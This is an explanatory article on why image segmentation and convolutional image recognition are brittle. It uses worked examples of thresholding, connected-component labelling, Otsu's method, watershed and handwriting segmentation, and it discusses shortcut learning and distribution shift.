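# Why image segmentation is brittle and why convolutional networks can recognise images without understanding them

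## What segmentation, connected components and convolutional recognition compute

Image segmentation divides a digital image into regions, one for each object, surface or category. Image recognition assigns a category name, such as "car" or "pneumonia", to a whole image or part of one. Most of this work has used two families of methods. The older one groups pixels by fixed rules about their brightness and whether they touch. Azriel Rosenfeld and John Pfaltz described how to label connected regions in 1966. The newer family, convolutional neural networks (CNNs), learns patterns from example images. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) traces CNNs to character recognition in the 1990s. It dates their present wide use to 2012, when a deep CNN beat the best existing methods in the ImageNet challenge, a contest in classifying photographs.

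### From a grid of numbers to connected components

Segmentation methods and convolutional networks both start from a grid of numbers. A greyscale image has one number per pixel, commonly from 0 for black to 255 for white, and a colour image has three. If every row of a six-by-six greyscale image is 10, 10, 10, 90, 90, 90, a person sees a dark area on the left and a brighter one on the right.

Thresholding picks a value T and marks every pixel brighter than T as foreground. With T = 50, each row becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. This grid of zeros and ones is a binary mask; more generally, a mask is the set of pixels assigned to one region or object. If a lamp adds 50 to every pixel, the rows become 60, 60, 60, 140, 140, 140, all 36 pixels pass the threshold, and the mask covers the whole image. This is the simplest form of brittleness, a large change in output caused by an input change that leaves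 the scene the same to a human observer. A threshold set at the image's average brightness would still give the correct mask under this lamp, but not under one that added 100 to the left half alone. The rows would then be 110, 110, 110, 90, 90, 90, the average would be 100, and the mask would cover the left half instead of the right.

Grouping the foreground pixels requires a rule about which pixels are neighbours. Under 4-neighbour connectivity, a pixel's neighbours are those that share a side with it. Under 8-neighbour connectivity, the four diagonal pixels count too. A connected component is a set of foreground pixels in which any two are joined by a path of neighbouring foreground pixels, and to which no other foreground pixel can be added without breaking this condition. A diagonal line one pixel thick and ten pixels long is therefore one component under the 8-neighbour rule but ten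 under the 4-neighbour rule.

Labelling gives each component its own number, but even when the labelling is correct, the highest number may not equal the number of objects, because a component is a property of the mask. Two coins that touch form one component, a dark strap across a bright bag can split the bag into two, and a single speck of noise forms its own component. The count is certain to be right only if the threshold has separated object from background at every pixel, each object appears in one piece, and there is a gap between any two objects.

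### Kinds of segmentation, and a score for them

A street scene might contain a pedestrian, a road, some sky and two parked cars, one partly hiding the other. Kirillov, He and colleagues (2018), in *Panoptic Segmentation*, divide such a scene into things, which are countable, and stuff, which is amorphous. *Semantic Image Segmentation* (2023), a survey, gives cars and pedestrians as examples of things, and road, sky, vegetation and buildings as examples of stuff.

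Semantic segmentation assigns each pixel only a class, so the two cars become one patch of "car". Instance segmentation returns a separate mask and class for each car and for the pedestrian, does not label road or sky, and allows masks to overlap. Panoptic segmentation assigns each pixel a class and an instance number. The two cars share a class but have different numbers, the sky is not divided into instances, and segments cannot overlap because each pixel has only one class and number.

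The usual score for a mask is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two masks divided by their combined area:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose the true mask is a 4-by-4-pixel square and the system returns the same square shifted one pixel to the right. The two squares overlap in 12 pixels and together cover 20, so the IoU is 12/20, or 0.6. A two-pixel shift lowers it to 8/24, or about 0.33. Averaging IoU over categories gives mIoU, which is often the main score reported for semantic segmentation.

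The same mask can score perfectly when the task is to label car pixels and zero when the task also requires separating the cars. Suppose two cars each cover 16 visible pixels and the system returns a single 32-pixel mask covering both. The IoU for the class "car" is 32/32, which is perfect. Kirillov and colleagues, however, match a predicted segment to a true one only if their IoU is strictly greater than 0.5, which guarantees that each true segment has at most one match. The merged mask's IoU with either car is 16/32, exactly 0.5, so neither car has a match. Their measure, panoptic quality, is the sum of the matched segments' IoUs divided by the number of matches plus half the number of unmatched segments. Here it is zero because there are no matches.

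### What a convolutional network computes

A CNN replaces the threshold with many small filters. Each filter is a grid of weights, often 3 by 3, that slides across the image. At every position the network multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products:

$$y(i,j)=b+\sum_{u=-1}^{1}\sum_{v=-1}^{1}w(u,v)\,x(i+u,\,j+v)$$

Here *x* is the image, *w* the nine weights, *b* a constant and *y* the output, which engineers call a feature map. (Signal-processing texts call this operation cross-correlation, and flip the filter for a true convolution. Dumoulin and Visin point out that the two are interchangeable when the network learns the weights.)

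A filter whose three rows are all −1, 0, 1, applied to the six-pixel image above with *b* = 0, subtracts the column on its left from the column on its right at each position. Where both columns are dark or both are bright, the result is 0. Where the filter straddles the step, the result is 3 × (90 − 10) = 240, so each row of the output is 0, 240, 240, 0. The output does not change if the lamp adds 50 to every pixel, the same disturbance that made the threshold fail. However, a sharp shadow on a blank wall that takes the brightness from 90 to 10 gives a response of the same size as the edge of a door, because the filter measures only the change in brightness and not its cause.

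The network uses the same weights at every position, so it needs fewer of them. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) uses colour images of 224 by 224 pixels as input. One 3 by 3 filter over three colour channels needs 27 weights, and the 64 filters of the first layer need 1,728. A single unit connected to every value in the image would need 150,528.

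After each convolution, a function called a ReLU sets negative values to zero. Without such a step, a stack of convolutions would amount to one larger linear filter. The ReLU lets the next layer respond to combinations of what the previous layer detected, such as two edges that meet in a corner. Pooling layers then shrink the maps. Max-pooling does this by keeping the largest value in each block, typically 2 by 2. In the example, pooling turns the row 0, 240, 240, 0 into 240, 240. This preserves the edge but loses its exact position, which makes the network more tolerant of small movements and less precise about where things are.

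How much of the picture can affect one unit? That region is the unit's receptive field. A single 3 by 3 layer gives a field three pixels across, and each further layer that moves its filter one pixel at a time (a stride of one) adds one pixel on either side. After L such layers the field is 2L + 1 pixels across, so two layers cover 5 pixels and three cover 7. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the general formula for a network with a single path from input to output,

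$$r=1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i$$

where *k* is the filter width and *s* the stride of each layer. Pooling with a stride of two doubles what every later layer adds. The 13 convolutional layers in one 16-layer network of Simonyan and Zisserman would by themselves reach 27 pixels; with four pooling layers in between, the formula gives 196, most of the image's width.

A unit's receptive field is only an upper bound on the area that influences it. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that influence falls off roughly as a bell curve, because central pixels affect a unit through many paths and outer pixels through few. For 24 layers of 3 by 3 filters with equal weights, their formula gives a standard deviation of 4 pixels, which puts about 95% of the influence along each axis within 8 pixels of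 the centre of a field 49 pixels across. That calculation assumes a simplified network, and they found that the effective field grows during training. Naming the object in a photograph does not always require a wide view either. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) report in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that a network with receptive fields of at most 9 by 9 pixels had the right ImageNet category among its five best guesses 70% of the time.

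The last layer produces one raw score *z* per category, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts scores of 4 for cow, 2 for horse and 1 for dog into probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The result depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of −6, −8 and −9 give the same probabilities. A picture that matches every category poorly can therefore still come out as "cow, 84%". A semantic segmentation network does the same thing at each pixel and produces a map of class scores.

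### What training rewards and what it leaves open

The weights start out mostly random. Training feeds the network labelled images and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. In the example, the loss is 0.17 if the animal is a cow and 2.17 if it is a horse. Simonyan and Zisserman trained their networks this way on 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories, going through the set 74 times.

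The objective rewards only a high probability for the right label on images like those in the training set, and does not specify which features should produce it. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small, fully connected network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. The network learned to use location. It did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters controlled for location. The design of a convolutional network would prevent it from using location this way, as they note, but not from counting white pixels.

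In that experiment, location is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the system is used. Ordinary testing cannot expose it, because developers usually split one collection of images at random into training and test sets, and the shortcut works equally well in both.

There are two accounts of why training ends in a bad rule. In the first, a misleading feature improves accuracy on the training data, so any network that does well there will use it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of surgical ink around skin lesions that doctors had already judged cancerous. In the second, good and bad rules score equally well, and arbitrary details of training decide between them. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks differing only in their random starting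 point often matched on held-out data but diverged on tests of other conditions, in computer vision and medical imaging as well as in language and health records. The first account alone cannot explain this, because under it such networks should share the same defects. Some failures are therefore not forced by the data, and a better network with the same test score may exist, but the usual procedure cannot identify it.

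A shortcut harms performance under distribution shift, when the images a system is used on differ from those it was trained on. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) treat data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals or wildlife cameras. A shift may introduce domains absent from training or change the proportions of familiar ones. Standard training did substantially worse after the shift on all ten of their datasets, but they had chosen the datasets partly for that reason. They also list shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including object recognition in driving images across locations, so a shift alone does not imply failure.

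Brittleness is distinct from both shortcuts and distribution shift. The fixed threshold had no training data, so it had no shortcut or distribution shift in this sense, but one lamp was enough to make it fail. Conversely, a network that relies on a shortcut such as location may give the same wrong answer despite blur, noise and dim light.

### Three questions in place of "understanding"

Critics often say that CNNs recognise images without understanding them. No experiment can settle that claim as it stands, so this report uses the term "scene meaning" for what a picture shows beyond category labels: which things are there, how they relate and what may happen next. Each part suggests a question that an experiment can answer.

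D'Amour and colleagues describe contrastive tests, which alter one aspect of an input and check whether the output changes as it should. These can test whether a system uses features that belong to the object. For example, a tester can keep the cow and replace the meadow, then keep the meadow and remove the cow. If the score for "cow" depends on the meadow instead of the cow, the system is not using the cow's features. People can disagree about what belongs to an object (an elephant's skin surely does, even if people recognise elephants by their outline), so a test has to state in advance which features it counts.

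Panoptic segmentation labels things but not the relations between them. A person riding a bicycle and a person standing beside one yield the same two labels. Even a flawless panoptic map doesn't record that the person is riding, although a later program might infer it from the positions of the masks. Keeping the same things and changing their arrangement tests whether a system represents relations. A unit in a convolutional network can respond to a relation only if its receptive field spans both things, but a receptive field that large doesn't guarantee that it will.

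*Does its output support the right expectation or action?* When a ball rolls out between parked cars, a child is more likely to follow. We can test the system by comparing its forecast with what happened next, or a vehicle's response to its output with what the situation required. Correct labels are neither necessary nor sufficient, since a car may mistake a fox for a dog and still brake as needed, or label the ball correctly and fail to slow down.

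## Counting objects that touch

To count cells on a slide, coins on a tray or grains on a belt, a program usually thresholds the picture and then counts the connected components of the mask. The University of Edinburgh's online guide to image processing applies this method to a photograph in which dead cells appear black. With pixel values of 150 or less as foreground, the program finds 163 components, which the guide describes as quite close to the number of dead cells. Some cells had merged into one component, and the threshold had removed others. The guide gives no true count, so the example doesn't measure the method's accuracy. On a photograph of turkeys, the same method returns 196 components, which include every turkey but also other parts of the picture.

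### Labelling in two passes

When a row-by-row scan reaches the second arm of a U-shaped object, it has not yet read the pixels that connect that arm to the first. Rosenfeld and Pfaltz (1966) solved this in *Sequential Operations in Digital Picture Processing* by assigning provisional labels and correcting them afterwards.

In the first pass, the program looks at each foreground pixel's neighbours above and to the left, which it has already visited. If none of them is foreground, the pixel gets a new label. Otherwise it gets the smallest label among them, and if they carry different labels, the program records that those labels are equivalent. In the second pass it replaces each label with the one that stands for its whole group of equivalents. Shapiro and Stockman (2000), in *Binary Image Analysis*, give this example, which uses 4-neighbour connectivity (dots are background):

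```
binary image       after pass 1       after pass 2
1 1 . 1 1 1 . 1    1 1 . 2 2 2 . 3    1 1 . 1 1 1 . 3
1 1 . 1 . 1 . 1    1 1 . 2 . 2 . 3    1 1 . 1 . 1 . 3
1 1 1 1 . . . 1    1 1 1 1 . . . 3    1 1 1 1 . . . 3
. . . . . . . 1    . . . . . . . 3    . . . . . . . 3
1 1 1 1 . 1 . 1    4 4 4 4 . 5 . 3    4 4 4 4 . 5 . 3
. . . 1 . 1 . 1    . . . 4 . 5 . 3    . . . 4 . 5 . 3
1 1 . 1 . . . 1    6 6 . 4 . . . 3    6 6 . 4 . . . 3
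1 1 . 1 . 1 1 1    6 6 . 4 . 7 7 3    6 6 . 4 . 3 3 3
```

The fourth pixel of the top row gets a new label, 2, because nothing yet links it to label 1. In the third row, the fourth pixel has a 1 to its left and a 2 above it, so it takes the 1 and the program records that 1 and 2 are equivalent. At the bottom right pixel, the program likewise records that 3 and 7 are equivalent. These two equivalences reduce the seven provisional labels to five components. The remaining labels are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so a program that reports the highest label as the count must first renumber them consecutively, or it will report six components instead of five.

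The 1966 program ran on an IBM 7090/94, stored the equivalences in a table and sorted the table between the passes. Later programs commonly use union-find, which stores each set of equivalent labels as a tree. An array holds the parent of each label, or 0 if the label is a root. For the grid above, the array is 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, so label 2 points to 1, label 7 points to 3, and the other five labels are roots. The find operation follows the parents up to the root, and the union operation joins two trees by making one root the parent of the other. The number of roots at the end is the number of components.

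In a large image the chains of parents can grow long. The usual remedy is path compression, in which each find operation makes every label it passes point straight to the root. Dillencourt, Samet and Tamminen (1992) proved in *A General Approach to Connected-Component Labeling for Arbitrary Image Representations* that this keeps the total work proportional to the number of pixels when an image is scanned row by row.

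### What one pixel can do

The pixel in row 7, column 3 of the grid lies between the small square labelled 6 and the hook labelled 4. If noise switches it on, the square and the hook become one object and the count falls from five to four.

An extra pixel at row 4, column 5 is more awkward because its effect on the count depends on the neighbour rule. None of the pixels that share a side with it is foreground, so under the 4-neighbour rule it becomes a sixth component. But it touches components 1, 4 and 5 at its corners, so under the 8-neighbour rule it joins them together, leaving three components in the image.

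Adding a foreground pixel that touches *k* different components changes the count by 1 − *k*. A pixel that touches none is a speck and adds one. The largest possible *k* is four, so one pixel can lower the count by up to three. Under the 4-neighbour rule, this is because the pixel has only four neighbours. Under the 8-neighbour rule it has eight, but any two that sit side by side in the ring around it are neighbours of each other, so if both are foreground they already belong to the same component. The pixel can therefore touch at most four separate components, one at each corner.

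Neither rule always matches intuition. Rosenfeld and Pfaltz drew a closed ring of pixels that touch only at their corners. Under the 8-neighbour rule, which counts diagonal contact, the ring is connected, but the background inside it also connects to the background outside through the corners. Under the 4-neighbour rule, which ignores diagonal contact, the ring is a set of separate pixels, yet it still cuts the inside off from the outside. A hexagonal grid avoids this paradox because neighbouring cells always share an edge. On square pixels, the 4-neighbour rule suits round grains that meet at a corner, and the 8-neighbour rule suits thin fibres.

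### Noise in a narrow gap

Suppose two vertical edges face each other across a gap one pixel wide and 20 pixels long. Noise turns each background pixel into foreground with probability 0.01, independently of the others. Under the 4-neighbour rule any such pixel inside the gap touches both edges, so the objects stay apart only if all 20 pixels remain background. The chance of a false bridge is

$$1-0.99^{20}\approx 0.18$$

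or about 18%. If the gap is two pixels wide, a bridge needs both pixels in the same row, and that has a probability of 0.01² = 0.0001 for each row:

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{20}\approx 0.002$$

Widening the gap from one pixel to two cuts the risk from 18% to 0.2% (or about 0.6% under the 8-neighbour rule, because a diagonal step also crosses the gap). This is a good reason to improve the lens before the algorithm. Doubling the magnification makes the gap two pixels wide and 40 long, and if the noise per pixel stays the same, the risk is still only 0.4%.

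Noise in the open background raises the count instead. In an empty area of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, the same 1% of noise switches on about 10,000 pixels. About 9,600 of them share no side with another switched-on pixel, so each counts as a separate component. A program can remove them by discarding every component below a minimum size, but this leaves the bridges, so the remaining errors tend to lower the count. Before this filtering, a speck can add one to the count while a bridge subtracts one, so the total may be right even though the program has found the wrong objects.

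The calculation is optimistic because it treats pixels as independent, whereas blur between two cells brightens the whole gap at once. A gap two pixels wide therefore offers much less protection than you would expect from the 0.2% figure.

### Choosing the threshold

A histogram counts how many pixels have each brightness. If it has one peak for the background and another for the objects, the valley between them is the natural place for a threshold. But as Otsu (1979), in *A Threshold Selection Method from Gray-Level Histograms*, pointed out, the valley in most real pictures is hard to locate. It may be broad or noisy, and it may vanish if one peak is much taller than the other. His method tries every threshold *t* and keeps the one with the largest between-class variance:

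$$\sigma_B^2(t)=q_1(t)\,q_2(t)\,[\mu_1(t)-\mu_2(t)]^2$$

Here *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the shares of pixels on either side of the threshold, and *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are their mean brightnesses. The squared term grows as the two means move further apart. The product of the shares is largest when the classes are equal in size, which makes the method less likely to split off a handful of extreme pixels. Since the total variance of the image is fixed, the same threshold also minimises the variance within the two classes.

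Dividing the result by the total variance gives a score between 0 and 1 that measures how well brightness separates the classes. Otsu got 0.894 for a letter A typed with a new ribbon and 0.853 for one typed with an old ribbon. Adding the same amount to every pixel leaves the score unchanged and moves the threshold by that amount, so Otsu's method still works under the lamp that made a fixed threshold of 50 fail.

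A brightness gradient does. Balarini and Nesmachnow (2016), in *A C++ Implementation of Otsu's Image Segmentation Method*, note that the method takes no account of where pixels lie in the image. Suppose a tray holds four grains, one in the middle of each quarter. Each grain is 40 levels brighter than the surface around it, and grain and surface cover equal areas. A lamp at the right-hand end makes each quarter 30 levels brighter than the one before:

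| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 50 | 80 | 110 | 140 |
| Grain | 90 | 120 | 150 | 180 |

Otsu's method puts the threshold between 110 and 120, where the between-class variance reaches its maximum of about 1,056. The first grain disappears, the second and third come out correctly, and the whole fourth quarter becomes foreground, so the program counts three. No other single threshold would work, because any value low enough to keep the first grain also marks the surface of the third quarter. Otsu's score provides some warning, since it falls from 1 for the same tray under even light to 0.69 here.

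Separate thresholds of 70, 100, 130 and 160 would find all four grains. In *Locally Adaptive Thresholding*, Girod (2013) slides a window over the image and applies Otsu's method to the histogram inside it. If a window is nearly uniform, he instead assigns all of it to foreground or background by its mean brightness. The exception matters because Otsu's method returns a threshold for any window with more than one brightness value, even if the only variation is noise on an empty tray.

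NI, a maker of industrial vision software, also recommends local thresholds for images with shadows or a strong gradient. According to its manual, the global method it calls "Inter Variance" requires the smallest class to be at least 5% of the largest. A slide with a few small cells on a wide background can fail that requirement even under perfect light.

### Watershed, markers and opening

Two coins that touch remain one component however well the threshold works, because the pixels at the point of contact really are coin. The watershed transform tries to separate such objects by their shape. A common version starts from a distance map, which Rosenfeld and Pfaltz also showed how to compute in two passes. Each foreground pixel gets its distance to the nearest background pixel, counted in horizontal and vertical steps. For two small diamonds that touch, the map is:

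```
. . . 1 . . . 1 . . .
. . 1 2 1 . 1 2 1 . .
. 1 2 3 2 1 2 3 2 1 .
. . 1 2 1 . 1 2 1 . .
. . . 1 . . . 1 . . .
```

Labelling finds only one component here, but the map has two peaks of 3 with a low point of 1 between them. Inverting the map turns the peaks into basins. The watershed transform floods each basin from its lowest point and builds a dam where the water from two basins meets. Here the dam falls where the objects touch, so the count is two.

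The weakness of the method is that every peak starts its own region, however slight the peak. Suppose noise switches off one pixel, the 2 just left of the first 3. The distances become:

```
. . . 1 . . . 1 . . .
. . 1 2 1 . 1 2 1 . .
. 1 . 1 2 1 2 3 2 1 .
. . 1 2 1 . 1 2 1 . .
. . . 1 . . . 1 . . .
```

Under the 4-neighbour rule, the left diamond now has four peaks: the cut-off pixel at its tip and three separate 2s, so the watershed transform divides the two objects into five regions. Engineers call this over-segmentation, and they have two common ways to reduce it.

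One is to flood only from markers, starting points that the user or another program picks beforehand. A simple rule places a marker on each connected patch of pixels whose distance is at least some chosen value. The other is morphological opening, which cleans the mask before labelling. Opening with a 3 by 3 square keeps only those pixels that some 3 by 3 block of solid foreground covers, so it removes specks and thin bridges. On the two diamonds, with the 4-neighbour rule throughout, the methods give these counts:

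| Method | Clean mask | One pixel switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling alone | 1 | 2 |
| Watershed from every peak | 2 | 5 |
| Watershed, markers at distance 3 or more | 2 | 1 |
| Watershed, markers at distance 2 or more | 2 | 4 |
| Opening with a 3 by 3 square, then labelling | 2 | 1 |

The strict marker rule loses the left diamond, which no longer has a pixel at distance 3, and the lenient rule splits it. Opening deletes that diamond because a 3 by 3 block no longer fits inside it. Even on the clean mask, opening shrinks each diamond from 13 pixels to 9. Labelling alone gives the right number after the noise, but by accident, since it counts the broken-off tip as one object and the two diamonds together as the other.

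Objects this small exaggerate the problem. A nucleus 30 pixels across keeps its shape if it loses a pixel, and a program can fill small holes before it computes the distances. But the choice between the two errors remains, because every setting in the table is an assumption about size. A marker rule that suits large cells will miss small ones, and an opening wide enough to cut a thick bridge will delete any cell narrower than the bridge.

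Using the distance map also means treating a narrow neck as the boundary between two objects. A single peanut-shaped cell may therefore be cut in two, and two cells that overlap by half may not be separated if there is no neck between them. A person separates overlapping coins partly by knowing what a coin looks like, which is one reason some people argue that segmentation needs recognition.

### When fixed rules are enough

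For a given mask and neighbour rule, there is only one correct way to divide the mask into components. Bolelli, Cancilla and colleagues (2020) could therefore concentrate on speed in *Towards Reliable Experiments on the Performance of Connected Components Labeling Algorithms*. Their test images include 343 masks of tissue under a microscope, with an average of 484 components each, along with scanned documents, fingerprints and surveillance frames. They check each program's output against that of a reference program, after renumbering the labels so that a different order does not count as an error.

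Only the second step, labelling, is exact. Bolelli and colleagues start from finished masks, some made with Otsu's method, and their correctness test does not check whether a component is a real cell. The University of Edinburgh's guide likewise treats labelling as the easy part and producing a good binary image as the hard part.

A factory can make most of the failures above rare by keeping the lamp, camera and background fixed and by spreading the parts out before they reach the camera. The advantages of the classical method then matter more. It needs no training images, and its running time is short and predictable because Otsu's method and labelling both take time proportional to the number of pixels. If the count is wrong, an engineer can open the mask, find the bridge or the missing grain, and see whether to change the light, the threshold or the spacing. In Balarini and Nesmachnow's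 tests, Otsu's method separated light balls from a dark background perfectly, but it could not separate the parts of a row of houses, whose greys covered too wide a range.

Microscopy allows less control, because cells grow against each other and stains vary. Otsu tried his method on two cell images, using two thresholds to separate background, cytoplasm and nucleus, and called the results successful. But the images were only 64 by 64 pixels and he reported no count of errors, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would handle crowded slides.

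A trained network can replace the threshold. If people have drawn a line of background between touching nuclei in its training masks, the network can learn to draw such a line where the brightness shows no gap, and ordinary labelling can then count the nuclei. But the network depends on its training images, so a new stain or microscope may cause a distribution shift, and an engineer can't fix the result by adjusting one threshold.

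Total counts are a poor way to choose between the two approaches, because merging one pair of cells and splitting another cell in two leaves the total unchanged. A useful test must match each predicted cell to one outlined by a person, and report mergers, splits and missed cells separately.

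## Reading letters that run together

Counting components works fairly well on printed text, because a gap usually surrounds each letter. In joined handwriting, the pen moves from one letter to the next without leaving the paper, so a whole word may form a single component. A program has to divide that component to read the word, but the rule about neighbouring pixels doesn't specify where to divide it.

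A program cannot recognise a letter until it has separated it from its neighbours, but it cannot tell where the letter begins and ends until it has recognised it. Engineers call this Sayre's paradox, after the philosopher Kenneth Sayre, who described it in a 1973 report on the machine reading of handwriting.

### One piece of ink, two readings

```
. . . . 1
. . . . 1
. 1 1 . 1
1 . . . 1
1 . . . 1
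. 1 1 1 1
```

This ink could be a "c" whose tail runs into an "l", or a "d" whose bowl is open at the top. If "og" follows, the word is "clog" or "dog". Under the 8-neighbour rule, the ink is one component either way. If the pen skips the fourth pixel of the bottom row, the ink forms two components, which fits "cl" but also fits a hastily written "d".

A better threshold would not help, because two writers can produce exactly the same pixels and mean different letters. Any program that gives one answer for these pixels will misread one of them. The rest of the word doesn't show which letters were meant, since both readings are English words, but a surrounding sentence about a blocked drain would.

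*CALText* (2021) reports that in handwritten Urdu, part of a letter can overlap several other letters or even other words, and some letters lie exactly on top of others. Gaps inside a word are sometimes wider than gaps between words, so a rule that starts a new word at each wide gap also fails.

People read joined handwriting every day, which would be impossible if the paradox were literally true. It does rule out a two-step procedure in which the first step must be finished and correct before the second begins, but a program can still make provisional cuts and revise them.

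### Marr's objection

People agree that a correct division of handwriting has one region per letter. The neuroscientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that images in general have no such agreed division. A nose, a head still attached to a body, or a man on horseback can each be an object or part of a larger one, depending on what the viewer has in mind, so the instruction to find the objects does not define a computation.

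Marr also doubted that the pixels contain enough information. In his photograph of two overlapping leaves, the brightness hardly changes along part of the edge between them, yet people see the edge easily. Conversely, the strongest changes in brightness often come from the lighting. He proposed that a vision system should first work out the distance and slant of the visible surfaces, using general assumptions, such as that surfaces are mostly continuous. It would decide only later which surfaces belong to a horse and which to a man.

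The argument about noses shows that segmentation needs a stated purpose, but not that segmentation is impossible once it has one. A fixed list of categories, or an alphabet, supplies that purpose by convention. Segment Anything, a 2023 model that outlines whatever a user points at, leaves part of the choice to the user. The example of the leaves shows that brightness alone is sometimes not enough, but it isn't evidence that a program must know about leaves. Marr thought that general knowledge of surfaces would be enough.

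Feldman, in *What is a visual object?*, later accepted that simple physical properties cannot define an object. He tried instead to define objects by how people organise a scene into a hierarchy of parts and wholes. On that view, the nose and the head can both be objects, at different levels, but a program must still determine which level the user wants.

### Letting interpretation guide the division

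Marr was arguing partly against the approach in *Experiments in Interpretation-Guided Segmentation*, where Tenenbaum and Barrow (1977) proposed using knowledge about a scene to guide the grouping of its pixels. *Research in Interactive Scene Analysis*, a report to NASA by Tenenbaum, Barrow and Weyl, describes how their program worked.

The program starts from small patches of equal brightness and gives each patch a set of possible labels. Two neighbouring patches may merge only if their sets have a label in common, and the merged patch keeps only the shared labels. Rules about the scene then remove labels that no longer fit. Suppose pictures hang only on walls, so a picture never touches a door. If two adjacent patches could each be "door" or "picture", the program can merge them safely, because either both belong to a door or both belong to a picture. It has then used knowledge about doors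 to locate the object before identifying it. This answers Sayre's circle, because neither locating nor identifying the object has to be complete before the other can make progress.

One experiment used an image of an air compressor of nearly uniform colour. Merging the patches with the least contrast between them, without guidance, gave a very unsatisfactory result. The researchers then supplied a three-dimensional model of the machine and its approximate position, which limited the parts that each pixel could show. With this information, the program produced eight labelled regions, including the motor, the pump and the tank. The researchers called this far from perfect but a considerable improvement.

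Another experiment used a picture of an empty room, with six labels (wall, door, floor, picture, baseboard and doorknob) and 264 initial patches. After applying its rules, the program made about 200 safe merges, then had to use contrast for the rest. Two patches also had to be labelled by hand. One was a bright reflection on the door frame, which fitted none of the six labels, and the other was a single pixel of baseboard. Without the baseboard label, the program could have labelled every patch "picture", because a photograph of a picture of a room satisfies all the rules.

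These experiments show that interpretation can improve a segmentation when the scene is simple and someone has written down the right knowledge. They provide little evidence about new scenes, because the researchers corrected the rules whenever the analysis of an image failed and then ran it again. Tenenbaum and Barrow later moved closer to Marr. In *Scene Modeling* (1981), they and Martin Fischler argued that the features of an image are often artifacts of viewpoint and lighting, and that a model should start from the physical structure of the scene.

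### Postponing the cut

*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes a method called heuristic oversegmentation. A simple program proposes many places to cut a word into letters, such as columns of the image that contain little ink. It deliberately proposes too many cuts to increase the chance that the right ones are among them.

The cuts become the nodes of a graph, with a start node before the first piece of ink and an end node after the last. An arc from one node to another stands for all the ink between them. For each arc, a recogniser, here a convolutional network, gives every possible letter a penalty, which is low if the ink looks like that letter. Each path from start to end uses every piece of ink exactly once and spells out one reading of the word. The best reading is the path with the smallest total penalty.

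Take the ambiguous word from above, with three candidate cuts that divide it into four pieces. The penalties here are invented for illustration, and the table shows only the best letter for each arc:

| Ink | Best letter | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Start to cut 1 | c | 0.6 |
| Start to cut 2 | d | 1.1 |
| Cut 1 to cut 2 | l | 0.9 |
| Cut 1 to cut 3 | b | 1.6 |
| Cut 2 to cut 3 | o | 0.3 |
| Cut 2 to end | q | 3.0 |
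| Cut 3 to end | g | 0.4 |

The Viterbi algorithm finds the best path by working from left to right. For each node *n* it computes the smallest total penalty *v* of any path that reaches it:

$$v_n=\min_{i}\,(c_i+v_{s_i})$$

Here *i* runs over the arcs that end at *n*, *c* is the penalty of an arc and *s* the node where it starts. The start node has *v* = 0, and the others follow:

- Cut 1: 0 + 0.6 = 0.6
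- Cut 2: the smaller of 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 and 0 + 1.1 = 1.1, so 1.1
- Cut 3: the smaller of 1.1 + 0.3 = 1.4 and 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, so 1.4
- End: the smaller of 1.4 + 0.4 = 1.8 and 1.1 + 3.0 = 4.1, so 1.8

Tracing the winning arcs back from the end gives "g", "o" and "d", so the program reads "dog", and cut 1 is false. A program that chose the best first letter before considering the rest would have picked "c", with a penalty of only 0.6, and ended up with "clog", at a total of 2.2. Using arcs also saves a lot of work, because 20 pieces of ink, with letters made of one or two pieces, can be divided in 10,946 ways but give only 39 arcs.

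The total of 1.8 for "dog" does not show how close the runner-up came. The penalty of the best path is therefore an unreliable measure of confidence, as LeCun and colleagues point out. A softmax over the five paths in this example, with each penalty as a negative score, gives "dog" about 44% and "clog" 29%. Context can easily reverse such a result. If the program adds 0.5 to the penalty for "dog" because the sentence is about drains, the total rises to 2.3 and "clog" wins.

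In *Recognition-based Segmentation of On-line Cursive Handwriting*, Flann also searched through the possible segmentations of a word, with a vocabulary of 10,000 English words. His input was the movement of the pen, which, unlike a scanned page, preserves the order of the strokes.

### Training without marked letters

Most arcs in such a graph contain something that isn't a letter, such as half of one or parts of two. The recogniser must give all of these a high penalty, which it won't learn to do from neatly separated letters. Labelling the fragments by hand is slow and hard to do consistently, because it's unclear, for example, whether the right half of an 8 should count as a 3.

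LeCun and colleagues avoided the question by training on whole strings. For an image labelled "dog", the program keeps only the paths that spell "dog", picks the one with the lowest penalty and adjusts the network's weights to reduce that penalty. A person can label the image by typing the word, without marking the cuts between letters.

In this simple version, some networks can minimise the penalty by giving every letter a low penalty everywhere, regardless of the image, a serious failure called collapse. One remedy is to reward the network only for giving the correct string a lower penalty than the other readings.

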